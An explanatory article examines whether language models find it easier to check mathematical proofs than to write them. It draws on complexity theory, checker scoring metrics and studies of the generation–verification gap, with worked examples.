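# Is checking a proof easier than finding one for language models?

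## What it means to prove, to check and to score a checker

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write mathematical proofs and judge whether a proof is correct. Researchers disagree about whether judging is easier for a model than writing. Those who think judging is easier cite a generator–verifier asymmetry, the claim that judging a solution takes less work or skill than producing it.

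The question matters because models now write proofs faster than experts can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with a version that a computer can check. A person or a model has to read the rest, and the value of those proofs depends a good deal on how much effort that takes.

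Bad mathematicians tended to write bad prose, Terence Tao observed in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, so readers could use the writing to help judge the mathematics. He thinks AI has broken that signal, because its text looks convincing whether or not the argument is right. A model's willingness to answer isn't much evidence of correctness either. Lauren Williams, part of the team behind First Proof, a challenge that put research-level problems to AI systems, said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that a model will produce a confident solution about 90% of the time. Many mathematicians now also use models to check proofs. Nature described two people who feed a chatbot's proof back to it, ask it to look for its own errors, and repeat this until it reports that the proof looks correct. The same article warned that language models miss many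 errors and report some that do not exist.

A prover, also called a "generator", is a model or person that writes a proof. A checker, also called a "verifier", "judge" or "grader", is a model or person that judges whether a given proof is valid.

### Informal and formal proofs

Most proofs are informal, which means they are written in ordinary mathematical prose and leave routine steps to the reader. Which steps are routine depends on the reader, so in practice an informal proof is considered valid once other mathematicians have gone through it and accepted it.

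This can go wrong or fail to finish. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a reviewer found a serious flaw that took him another year to fix. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. His proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with large computer calculations, and after years of review the referees could not certify it as a whole, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

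Certifying a proof means establishing that all of it is valid. Refuting a proof means showing that it contains a fatal flaw, while refuting a statement means showing that it is false. Refuting a proof leaves open whether the statement is true. A reviewer found a fatal flaw in Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem is true.

Hales looked for a way to have a computer check his argument, which requires a formal proof. The author writes the statement and every inference in a fixed logical language, of which Lean is the best known, and a program checks them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean does this with a small piece of code, the kernel, which applies basic logical axioms and confirms that there are no gaps. How persuasive the proof is doesn't affect the check, and its length matters little. Mint's *Two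 separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community took about a day to certify a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote with Claude and released in November 2026.

For formal proofs the question has a fairly clear answer, because checking is mechanical once the proof exists. But someone has to write the formal version. Mathematicians call the ratio of its length to that of the human proof the "de Bruijn factor". According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), this factor is probably very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few theorems there have a formal proof. Someone also has to confirm that the code states the theorem people care about, because the kernel would also accept a correct proof of a subtly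 different statement. Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* raised this point about the Riemann files before the Lean community had confirmed the statement as well.

Models have also been better at writing proofs in prose than in code. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on problems from an undergraduate competition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing informally, solved four times as many as the best formal prover considered. Formal proving has improved a lot since then, as the Riemann proof shows, but more than half of OpenAI's October results had no formal version. The disagreement about checking concerns informal proofs like these.

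### A right answer can rest on an invalid proof

The easiest way to check a piece of mathematics is to look only at the final answer. For example, a problem might be to find every prime number p for which p² + 2 is also prime. The answer is p = 3, which gives 11.

A valid proof starts from the fact that any prime p other than 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3. In either case p² leaves remainder 1, so p² + 2 is a multiple of 3. It is also larger than 3, so it cannot be prime. That leaves p = 3, for which p² + 2 = 11 is prime.

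Now suppose a model instead writes: "For p = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the values are 6, 11, 27, 51 and 123. Only 11 is prime. The others are all multiples of 3, and this pattern continues. Therefore p = 3." The answer and the arithmetic are right, and the pattern does continue. But the model has given no reason why it continues, and finding that reason was the whole problem. A program that compares final answers would give this full marks.

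Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took problems with known final answers, kept only the solutions that reached the right one, and had human judges grade the arguments. OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its score once the proof had to be correct as well, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8%. Both models date from 2025, so the figures are old. The difference between them is more useful, because it shows that we can't estimate a model's proof score by taking a fixed percentage off its final-answer score. Research problems often have no short answer to compare. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that the First Proof problems call for end-to-end arguments, whose correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

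A proof can count as valid and still contain mistakes. Suppose another model writes the good proof above but claims that every prime other than 3 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. This is false, because 5 leaves remainder 2. The next line, that p² leaves remainder 1, is still true, and a reader can repair the argument in a few words. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked expert annotators to separate fatal errors, which invalidate the overall chain of reasoning, from recoverable errors, which a minor correction or extra justification can fix. The slip about remainders is probably recoverable, but a strict grader could object that the proof never deals with about half of the primes, and might be right.

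Every study of checking therefore has to decide which omissions a correct proof may contain. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote guidelines for this and refined them after a trial run of about 300 proofs. A checker can disagree with the human verdict because it missed an error or because it applies a different standard for omissions.

### Four tasks that go by the name of checking

Papers on model checkers do not all set the same task, and a good result on one need not carry over to another.

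The simplest task is to judge a whole proof valid or flawed. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), the checker gives one verdict on the entire proof, with no score and no comment on individual steps. This task is the closest to what a journal needs from a referee, but also the easiest to get right by luck. For example, a checker might correctly reject the pattern-spotting proof above but give the false reason that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17).

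Asking a checker for the first wrong step makes it less likely to be right by luck. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of proofs that people have labelled step by step, separately scores how well a checker judges single steps, judges whole responses and locates errors. But the first wrong step in a model-written proof is often a trivial slip well before the flaw that invalidates the proof, so Kong and colleagues had their annotators read each proof to the end.

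Competition graders give marks instead. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, each problem is worth seven points, and an incomplete solution can earn some of them. The pattern-spotting proof might get one point for noticing the multiples of 3, and the proof with the false remark about remainders might get perhaps six. A checker can give marks within one point of the human mark almost every time and still be unreliable about validity, because a proof with a hole may get six points and a valid proof seven.

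The remaining task is to choose among several proofs of the same statement. In best-of-n selection, a prover writes n proofs and the user keeps the one that a checker scores highest. The checker only has to rank the proofs correctly. It doesn't have to determine whether any of them is valid, and it will pick one even if all of them are flawed. Dekoninck and colleagues found that standard selection methods raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and that a method based on ranking the proofs raised it to 47%, so more than half of the proofs selected by the ranking method were still wrong.

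The checker's task also depends on what it is given. Some studies supply a reference solution, a known correct proof that sometimes comes with a marking scheme, and the checker can compare the submitted proof with that solution. Open problems have no reference solution.

### Scoring a checker

A checker that gives whole-proof verdicts can fail in two ways. It can judge a flawed proof valid, which is a false acceptance, or it can judge a valid proof flawed, which is a false alarm. Two rates keep track of these:

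- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid proofs that the checker accepts.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed proofs that the checker rejects.

Either one is easy to push to 100% by itself. A checker that accepts everything has a perfect TPR and a TNR of zero. If most of the proofs in the test happen to be valid, it will even have a respectable accuracy. To guard against this, several papers report balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates:

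balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers when they are far apart. A checker with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.40 has an ordinary average of 0.68 but a balanced F1 of 0.56. A checker that accepts everything gets a balanced F1 of zero. *Hard2Verify* notes that balanced F1 differs from the usual F1 score in statistics, which uses precision (the share of accepted items that are valid) instead of TNR. Some papers still call balanced F1 "F1".

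These rates are measured against human verdicts, which contain errors. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about a tenth of their proofs, and the judges agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p of about 5%. The true error rate could be somewhat higher, because the judges' errors may not be independent. Most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, and if a flaw is subtle enough for one judge to miss, the other may well miss it too, so that they agree on a wrong verdict.

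### What an acceptance is worth

A user most wants to know how likely a proof is to be valid once the checker has accepted it. That depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of proofs that were valid to begin with.

Take a checker with a TPR of 0.79 and a TNR of 0.73, rates rounded from those that Kong and colleagues measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its balanced F1 is 0.76. Give it 100 proofs, of which 30 are valid. It accepts about 24 of the valid ones (0.79 × 30). It also accepts about 19 of the 70 flawed ones, since it fails to reject 27% of them. Of the 43 or so proofs it accepts, only about 56% are valid. Now give the same checker 100 proofs of which 80 are valid:

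| | 30 of 100 valid | 80 of 100 valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 23.7 | 63.2 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 18.9 | 5.4 |
| Valid share of accepted proofs | 56% | 92% |
| Valid proofs rejected | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| Flawed proofs rejected | 51.1 | 14.6 |
| Flawed share of rejected proofs | 89% | 46% |

The checker's TPR, TNR and balanced F1 are the same in the right-hand column, so it is no better at checking. But its acceptances have become fairly reliable, and its rejections are now wrong more than half the time.

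At any base rate, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by TPR / (1 − TNR), which here is 0.79 / 0.27, or about 2.9. Odds of 30 to 70 become roughly 88 to 70. In the collection that Dekoninck and colleagues assembled, 43% of the proofs were correct, and at that base rate about 69% of the proofs this checker accepts would be valid. But they had picked problems aiming for models to solve about half of them. On problems so hard that only 5 proofs in 100 are valid, the share of accepted proofs that are valid falls to 13%.

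The formula also shows that raising the TNR does more than raising the TPR to make accepted proofs trustworthy. With 30 valid proofs in 100, raising the TPR from 0.79 to 1 lifts the valid share of accepted proofs only from 56% to 61%. Raising the TNR to 0.95 instead lifts it to 87%. Balanced F1 can hide this difference because it treats the two rates alike.

This assumes that the two rates stay fixed when the mix of proofs changes, but they may not. Kong and colleagues dropped proofs that were trivial to judge, so a checker might do better than 0.79 and 0.73 on an ordinary batch. It might do worse on research mathematics.

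### Three views

One view is that checking is easier than proving for a language model, because the checker is given an argument that the prover had to find. Another is that checking an informal proof can be as hard as finding one, because the checker may have to supply steps the author left out. A third is that only refuting a proof is easy, because it takes only one fatal flaw, and that certifying a proof is hard because the checker must rule out such flaws throughout.

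## The view that checking is easier than proving

People who expect language models to check proofs more easily than they write them rely on the idea that checking a solution is usually easier than coming up with one. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give the examples of a crossword, which is much quicker to check than to solve, and mathematics homework, where reading the instructor's solution usually takes much less effort than finding one. They explain that somebody else has already done the creative part. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps a computation needs, has a precise version of this idea.

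### P and NP

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds a fixed polynomial in the input length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) defines this by the worst case, so the algorithm has to stay within the limit on every input.

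The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers come with a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Formally, a problem is in NP if there are a constant k and a polynomial-time checking relation R such that, for every input w:

the answer to w is yes ⇔ there is a string y with |y| ≤ |w|ᵏ for which R(w, y) holds

Here y is the certificate and the vertical bars denote length, so the certificate can't be vastly longer than the question.

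One problem in NP is subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the list 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66 and the target 115, the answer is yes, and the certificate is 14, 23, 37, 41. Checking it takes three additions, while finding it by trying every selection could mean going through all 2⁶ = 64 of them. With 60 numbers there are more than a billion billion selections, but checking a certificate still takes fewer than 60 additions. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every list.

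Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. If P and NP differ, some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but Cook reports that most complexity theorists believe they do, partly because a vast number of programmers and engineers have looked for fast algorithms for such problems and failed.

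### Searching for a formal proof

Formal proofs fit this pattern well. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. One common rule allows B to be written once A and "A implies B" have both appeared. A program can check a line against this rule by trying every pair of earlier lines. A proof with m lines needs fewer than m³ tries, and each try compares a few strings, so the total work is polynomial in the length of the proof.

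To compare this with the work of finding a proof, Arora and Barak define the following problem for a formal system A:

THEOREMS = {(S, 1ⁿ) : S has a formal proof of length at most n in system A}

The input is a statement S and a length limit n written in unary, as a row of n ones. Unary matters because polynomial time is relative to the length of the input. In decimal, a limit of a billion takes only ten digits, so the proof could be exponentially longer than the input, and a checker couldn't read it in polynomial time. In unary, the proof is never longer than the input, so it can serve as the certificate, which puts the problem in NP.

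The problem is also NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that an algorithm can translate every other NP problem into it in polynomial time. Buss (1995) proved this even for propositional logic, which deals only with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*. The reason is easier to see in richer systems, which can state that some selection of the numbers in a subset-sum puzzle adds up to the target. If such a selection exists, the statement has a short proof, consisting of the selection and the addition that checks it. If none exists, the statement is false, and a sound system has no proof of it. A fast method for deciding which statements have short proofs would therefore solve every subset-sum puzzle and, because subset sum is NP-complete, every other problem in NP.

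A program could also use a fast yes-or-no test to find the proofs themselves. It could test whether a short enough proof starts with a given symbol, keep the first symbol that gets a yes, and repeat for the next symbol. This is why Cook writes that if P equals NP, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length.

Gödel (1956) raised the question in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, before the terms P and NP existed. He considered a machine that determines whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of n symbols, and asked how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with n for the best possible machine. If the number grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, machines could completely replace the mental work of mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms. Mathematicians would choose n so large that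 if the machine found no proof, it would make no sense to keep thinking about the problem.

The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. Gödel himself thought that finding proofs might not be hard. He considered it quite possible that φ(n) grows that slowly, because mathematicians had found methods for other finite problems that were far faster than trial and error. He also claimed that φ(n) is at least proportional to n, which Buss later proved. That bound is weak, because reading a proof of n symbols takes about n steps.

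### Easy checking is part of the definition

*The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) defines a proof system for a set L of statements as a polynomial-time computable function f that maps every string to a member of L and reaches every member of L. If f(x) = y, then x is a proof of y. *Propositional Proof Complexity* (Pitassi, 2002) puts this in terms of a checker, a polynomial-time algorithm V that takes a statement x and a string p. V must accept (x, p) for at least one p if x is in L (completeness) and for no p otherwise (soundness).

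On this definition, a string only counts as a proof if an algorithm can check it quickly, so we can't treat the ease of checking as a discovery about proofs. Cook and Reckhow wanted to know how long proofs have to be. They studied tautologies, formulas that are true whatever truth values their variables take, such as "P or not P". One way to prove a tautology is to write out its truth table, which a program can check row by row. But a formula with 30 variables has a table with 2³⁰ rows, more than a billion. Checking the table is therefore very slow relative to the length of the formula, even though it is fast relative to the length of the table.

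Cook and Reckhow asked whether any conventional proof system has short proofs for all tautologies, where "short" means no longer than a fixed polynomial in the formula's length. They conjectured that none does. If they are right, some tautologies have no proof in these systems that anyone could check in a reasonable time, even though the time needed to check a proof is polynomial in the proof's length.

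### What follows for a language model

Complexity theory supports a narrower claim than "checking is easier than proving". In a fixed formal system, checking a proof takes time polynomial in the proof's length. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for every statement and every n, whether the statement has a proof of at most n symbols.

This is a claim about the worst case, because it covers "every statement". Cook notes that even if P differs from NP, there may be polynomial-time algorithms that work on most inputs. The theorems mathematicians care about could be much easier to prove than the hardest statements of the same length. Difficulty also depends on the formal system, since a statement can have a short proof in one system and only long proofs in another. The theory doesn't show that checking is easy in general, because NP contains only problems with certificates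 that are easy to check. For example, anyone can write a program that stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops.

The theory is about how many steps a checking algorithm takes, and that algorithm never makes a mistake. A trained language model sometimes gives the wrong verdict, and we can't infer how often from a theorem about numbers of steps. The algorithm also needs a formal proof, whereas an informal proof leaves out steps.

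Cook writes that if P equals NP, finding proofs that people can understand would reduce to finding an algorithm that recognises such proofs. He describes finding algorithms that recognise good results as a fundamental problem in artificial intelligence. A language model that reads proofs could be such an algorithm, but we need experiments to find out whether it works well.

The theory gives a reason to expect that checking will be easier for models. The number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length, and a prover has to find one that works, while a checker only has to go through a single argument line by line. A model that knows the relevant mathematics and can reliably follow one step at a time could, in principle, check a long proof that it would never have found.

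### Training on the premise

In 2021 Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to language models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They gave "verification being a simpler task than generation in general" as one reason why checkers should help. They collected GSM8K, 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps, and briefly trained a prover on them. The prover wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On new problems, they used best-of-n selection with 100 solutions per problem.

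With enough training data, adding the checker improved the results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so this result is mainly of historical interest. It is also weaker evidence for the premise than it might seem. The labels depended only on final answers, so the checker learned to accept flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large prover with a small checker did much better than a small prover with a large checker. They suspected that the checker often relied on fairly coarse heuristics instead of verifying thoroughly. A checker can be useful because it has learned what a particular prover's bad solutions look like, even if it can't follow the argument.

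In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei makes a broader claim, that many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. For example, a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any visitor can quickly tell whether it works. He also gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

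Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with an answer key can check the final answer to a competition problem, and a programmer with good test cases can check code without reading it. A reference solution probably helps less with checking a proof, because a valid proof may use a different argument.

From this he derives "verifier's law", the claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. In his view, training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, and when checks take seconds, can run in parallel, closely track the quality of the solution, and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Formal proofs meet most of these conditions. For informal proofs, it is unclear whether a model's verdict tracks quality closely enough, so Wei's argument leaves their case unsettled. If his law is right, training should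 also narrow the asymmetry over time, since models will get better at producing whatever is easy to check.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found a way to measure how much a model gains from checking. A prover writes many solutions, a checker scores them, and the researchers give more weight to the solutions with high scores. The generation–verification gap is the resulting improvement in average performance. For a prover f and a checker g:

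gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the prover's average performance, measured in the main experiments as the share of its solutions with the right final answer. The term û_g is the checker's score for a solution, and w turns this score into a weight. In the simplest case, w is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for all others, so the checker discards the low-scoring solutions. The expression f[w(û_g)] stands for the prover's solutions after this reweighting. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures what the model gains from checking its own work.

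Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20. It writes four solutions and then judges them:

| Solution | Answer | Correct? | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten pairs that each add up to 21 | 210 | Yes | Accept |
| B: 20 × 21 / 2 | 210 | Yes | Accept |
| C: ten pairs that each add up to 20 | 200 | No | Accept |
| D: 20 × 19 / 2 | 190 | No | Reject |

Two of the four solutions are correct, so J(f) is 50%. The model keeps A, B and C, of which two are correct, so its performance after checking is 66.7% and the gap is 16.7 percentage points. If it had rejected A and kept the other three, only one of the three would have been correct, and the gap would have been −16.7 points.

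A model that already gets 99% of its solutions right can gain at most one percentage point, however well it checks them. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible. In the example, the gain is 16.7 points out of a possible 50, so the relative gap is about 33%.

### When checking helped

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. These were base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but not trained further. Each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem and scored each solution once.

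With nearly all of the methods, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own work, even though they solved some of the problems. With some methods, such as asking the model to reason before giving a score out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that computation, so each doubling would add about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no similar trend. The growth in the relative gap is probably the study's best support for the premise, since it means that larger models removed a larger share of the errors that remained. It is less clear that this trend holds for current models, which go through much more training after pretraining. When Song and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on models with such training, the results were noisier.

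They also had different models prove and check. The table gives the gap in percentage points on GSM8K for Qwen-2 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters (B), when the checker reasoned before giving a score:

| Prover | 0.5B checker | 1.5B checker | 7B checker | 72B checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
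| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Larger checkers generally helped more, and larger provers generally gained less. Song and colleagues explain the second trend by saying that a stronger prover's errors are harder to detect. Part of the trend must also come from stronger provers making fewer errors for the checker to remove, but this can't explain the negative numbers. The smallest checker made the largest prover's results worse, which means it tended to prefer wrong solutions to right ones. If checking were easy enough for a weak model to do it for a much stronger one, the number in the bottom-left corner would be positive.

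On some tasks even large models gained almost nothing. The Qwen-2 models correctly answered between 7% and 41% of the factual questions in Natural Questions, but every gap was below one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the relevant fact in training or did not, and that looking at a proposed answer adds little.

Sudoku is a more surprising case. A general version of the puzzle is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check. Song and colleagues used 4 × 4 puzzles, where checking a solution only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains the numbers 1 to 4. But the Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters had gaps of about zero. Only the 72-billion-parameter model gained, from 9% correct to 26%. Song and colleagues think the smaller models lacked the reasoning ability to do the check and had probably seen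 much less Sudoku checking than mathematics checking in pretraining. So a task can be easy to check in the sense of complexity theory and still be too hard for a particular model to check.

The gains also stopped when the researchers repeatedly trained models on the solutions they had accepted. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The solutions became less varied, possibly because the models failed to recognise correct answers that they rarely produced.

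### A positive gap does not make a checker reliable

When a checker only accepts or rejects, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by TPR / (1 − TNR), as it does for proofs. So if a prover gets some solutions right and some wrong, the gap is positive whenever the checker accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than flawed ones, though its verdicts can still contain little information about which solutions are correct. For example, if half the solutions are correct and the checker has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.20, about 54% of the solutions it accepts are correct. The gap is positive, but the checker still accepts 80% of the flawed solutions.

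Even when the gap between checking and solving is large, most of the solutions a model accepts can be wrong. The largest Qwen-2 model checked its own Sudoku solutions, and about three quarters of those it kept were incorrect. When Song and colleagues asked Qwen-1.5 models to score their own GSM8K solutions out of ten, models of every size gave ten most often.

A positive gap doesn't show that a model checks better than it solves. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems and, when checking its solutions, accepts 90% of the correct ones and rejects 30% of the incorrect ones. It judges only 84% of its solutions correctly, which is worse than the 90% it would get by accepting them all. But 92% of the solutions it accepts are correct, compared with 90% of all its solutions, so the gap is still positive.

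These experiments also tested something easier than checking a proof. On GSM8K and MATH, Song and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so a checker could have solved the problem itself and compared answers without reading the argument. This shortcut doesn't work for a proof, because the checker is given the conclusion and has to judge whether the argument establishes it.

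## The view that checking an informal proof can be as hard as finding one

Informal proofs leave out steps, but the argument for easy checking assumes that the checker can see the whole proof. To tell whether a line follows from the lines before it, the checker has to supply any missing steps. Supplying a step means proving something, even if it is small, so if the gaps are large enough, the checker has to redo the prover's work.

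### Filling in the gaps

The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane defined a proof as rigorous if someone has written it, or could write it, as a series of inferences from the axioms of set theory, each following a stated rule. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) thinks this sets the standard too high, because the proofs mathematicians write depart from it significantly. The definition makes some room for proofs that could be written this way, but the checker then has to judge whether a formal version exists without seeing one. There is also no single accepted theory of what an informal proof has to contain. In *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, Tanswell (2024) argues that different models of informal proof explain different parts of what mathematicians mean by rigour well.

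In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) list three things a reader may have to do at each step: determine that the step needs a justification, infer which one the proof's author had in mind, and evaluate whether it is correct.

How much work this takes depends on how far apart the written lines are. As a toy example, suppose that a full derivation has 60 steps with two possible moves at each step, and that the checker fills gaps by trying every sequence of moves:

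| What the author writes down | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|
| Every step | Check 60 steps |
| The statement reached after every 10 steps | Try up to 6 × 2¹⁰, or about 6,000 sequences |
| The statement reached halfway | Try up to 2 × 2³⁰, or about 2 billion sequences |
| Only the theorem | Try up to 2⁶⁰, or more than a billion billion sequences |

The numbers aren't realistic, because nobody searches this blindly, but they show why people can disagree about how hard it is to check the same kind of proof. A few well-chosen intermediate statements remove almost all of the work, which supports the view that checking is easier. The amount of work depends mostly on the longest gap, though. If an author writes out 20 of the steps and skips the other 40 in a row, the checker still faces about a trillion sequences, so a proof can be detailed in most places and still be very hard to check.

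### One theorem at three levels of detail

Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes has a short proof, which an author can write in more or less detail. Here is a detailed version:

> Take any finite list of primes p₁, …, pₙ and let N = p₁ × … × pₙ + 1. Since N is greater than 1, it has a smallest divisor q greater than 1. Any divisor of q also divides N, so q has no divisor between 1 and itself, which makes it prime. If q were in the list, it would divide the product p₁ × … × pₙ. It would then also divide N minus that product, which is 1. This is impossible, so q is a prime outside the list, and therefore no finite list contains every prime.

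This proof includes every idea, so the checker only has to confirm familiar facts about division, such as that a number which divides two others also divides their difference. It is still informal because it relies on the checker to know those facts.

A textbook might shorten it:

> Given primes p₁, …, pₙ, let N = p₁ × … × pₙ + 1. None of these primes divides N, so N has a prime factor outside the list.

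The checker now has to supply two small arguments, one showing that dividing N by any prime in the list leaves remainder 1, and one showing that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. A checker could also fill the gap wrongly by assuming that N itself must be prime, which is false because 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30031 = 59 × 509. The proof still works in this case because 59 and 509 are not in the list, but the checker would have accepted it because of a false assumption.

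An author could also write:

> Suppose there were only finitely many primes. This is clearly impossible.

To confirm this, the checker has to think of multiplying the primes and adding 1, or of some other argument that works, which is the same task the prover had. A mathematician or a model can recall the proof of Euclid's theorem, but for a new theorem they would have to find the argument themselves.

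Many real proofs lie somewhere between the textbook version and "clearly", even if the extreme case never comes up because a referee would refuse to call it a proof.

Gaps also make errors harder to notice. Inglis and Alcock used a flawed proof that there are infinitely many primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. It starts with a supposedly complete list of these primes, multiplies them together and adds 4. The result also leaves remainder 1, and none of the listed primes divides it. The proof then relies on the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. If the list contains only 5, for example, the result is 9, whose only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3.

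Here the author stated the false claim. If the author had left it out, a checker would have had to work out that the argument needs it before noticing that it is false. The proof's resemblance to a valid one could also mislead the checker, because the matching claim for remainder 3 is true. A product of primes with remainder 1 also has remainder 1, so a number with remainder 3 must have a prime factor with remainder 3. There are infinitely many primes with remainder 1, as the theorem says, but knowing this doesn't help the checker see that the proof fails to establish it.

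### Is verification easier in general?

In a forum post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking is not always easier than finding. He thinks people get the opposite idea from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition, so the comparison holds only for problems of that kind. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts.

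A commenter on the post compared the halting example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, but checking whether a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough takes very precise instruments. However, a customer who receives a borderline pile can just ask for a taller one. The commenter conceded that verification is not easier in plenty of cases, but was less sure that those cases matter when people delegate work.

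A checker can send back any proof with a step it can't follow. This makes checking easier and gives the prover more work. However, the checker is then judging whether a proof is easy to follow as well as valid, so it will raise false alarms on correct but terse proofs.

A reply defending the post said that verification is hard because the verifier has to work for every input, including inputs an adversary picked to fool it. Asking for a clearer case won't help, because an adversary can supply something that looks clear and is wrong. The reply accepted that checking is often easier in everyday life, but attributed this partly to people's tendency to outsource work they can check. It also claimed that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence.

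One commenter replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching errors. The commenter also granted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software.

Best-of-n selection can have an effect similar to an adversary's, even when no person or model intends to deceive the checker. If all n proofs are flawed, selection favours the one whose flaw the checker is worst at detecting. A checker that does well on ordinary proofs could therefore do worse on proofs selected this way.

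Another commenter thought the halting example was unfair because it compares writing one program with judging all of them, and suggested using a number that is the product of two primes instead. Multiplying 59 by 509 to get 30031 takes much less work than factoring 30031, which is what a verifier who sees only the product has to do. The verifier's job is easy if the factors come with the number. Others in the discussion insisted that verifying something means checking a proof of it, and that a verifier can reject any proof that is too hard to check. One of them admitted that this makes verification easy "somewhat tautologically". An informal proof is an intermediate case, like a number that comes with some of its factors.

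One commenter used the definitions of complexity theory to argue that verifying never has to be harder than generating if we can choose the proof system. Suppose an algorithm A finds a proof of any statement that has one, and otherwise reports that there is none. We can then define a new system in which every proof is the empty string, and the verifier checks a statement by running A on it. If the original system proves every true statement and no false ones, the new system does too. Verifying in the new system takes no more work than generating in the original one. The commenter conceded that generating can be easier than verifying in a fixed proof system, and said that the construction shows only the trivial fact that P is contained in NP, while the substantial claim is that P and NP differ.

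The empty string plays the same role as the phrase "this is clearly impossible" does in the shortest proof of Euclid's theorem. This reply shows that checking a statement need not be harder than proving it, but in its example the two take the same work. It therefore doesn't refute the view that checking can be as hard as proving.

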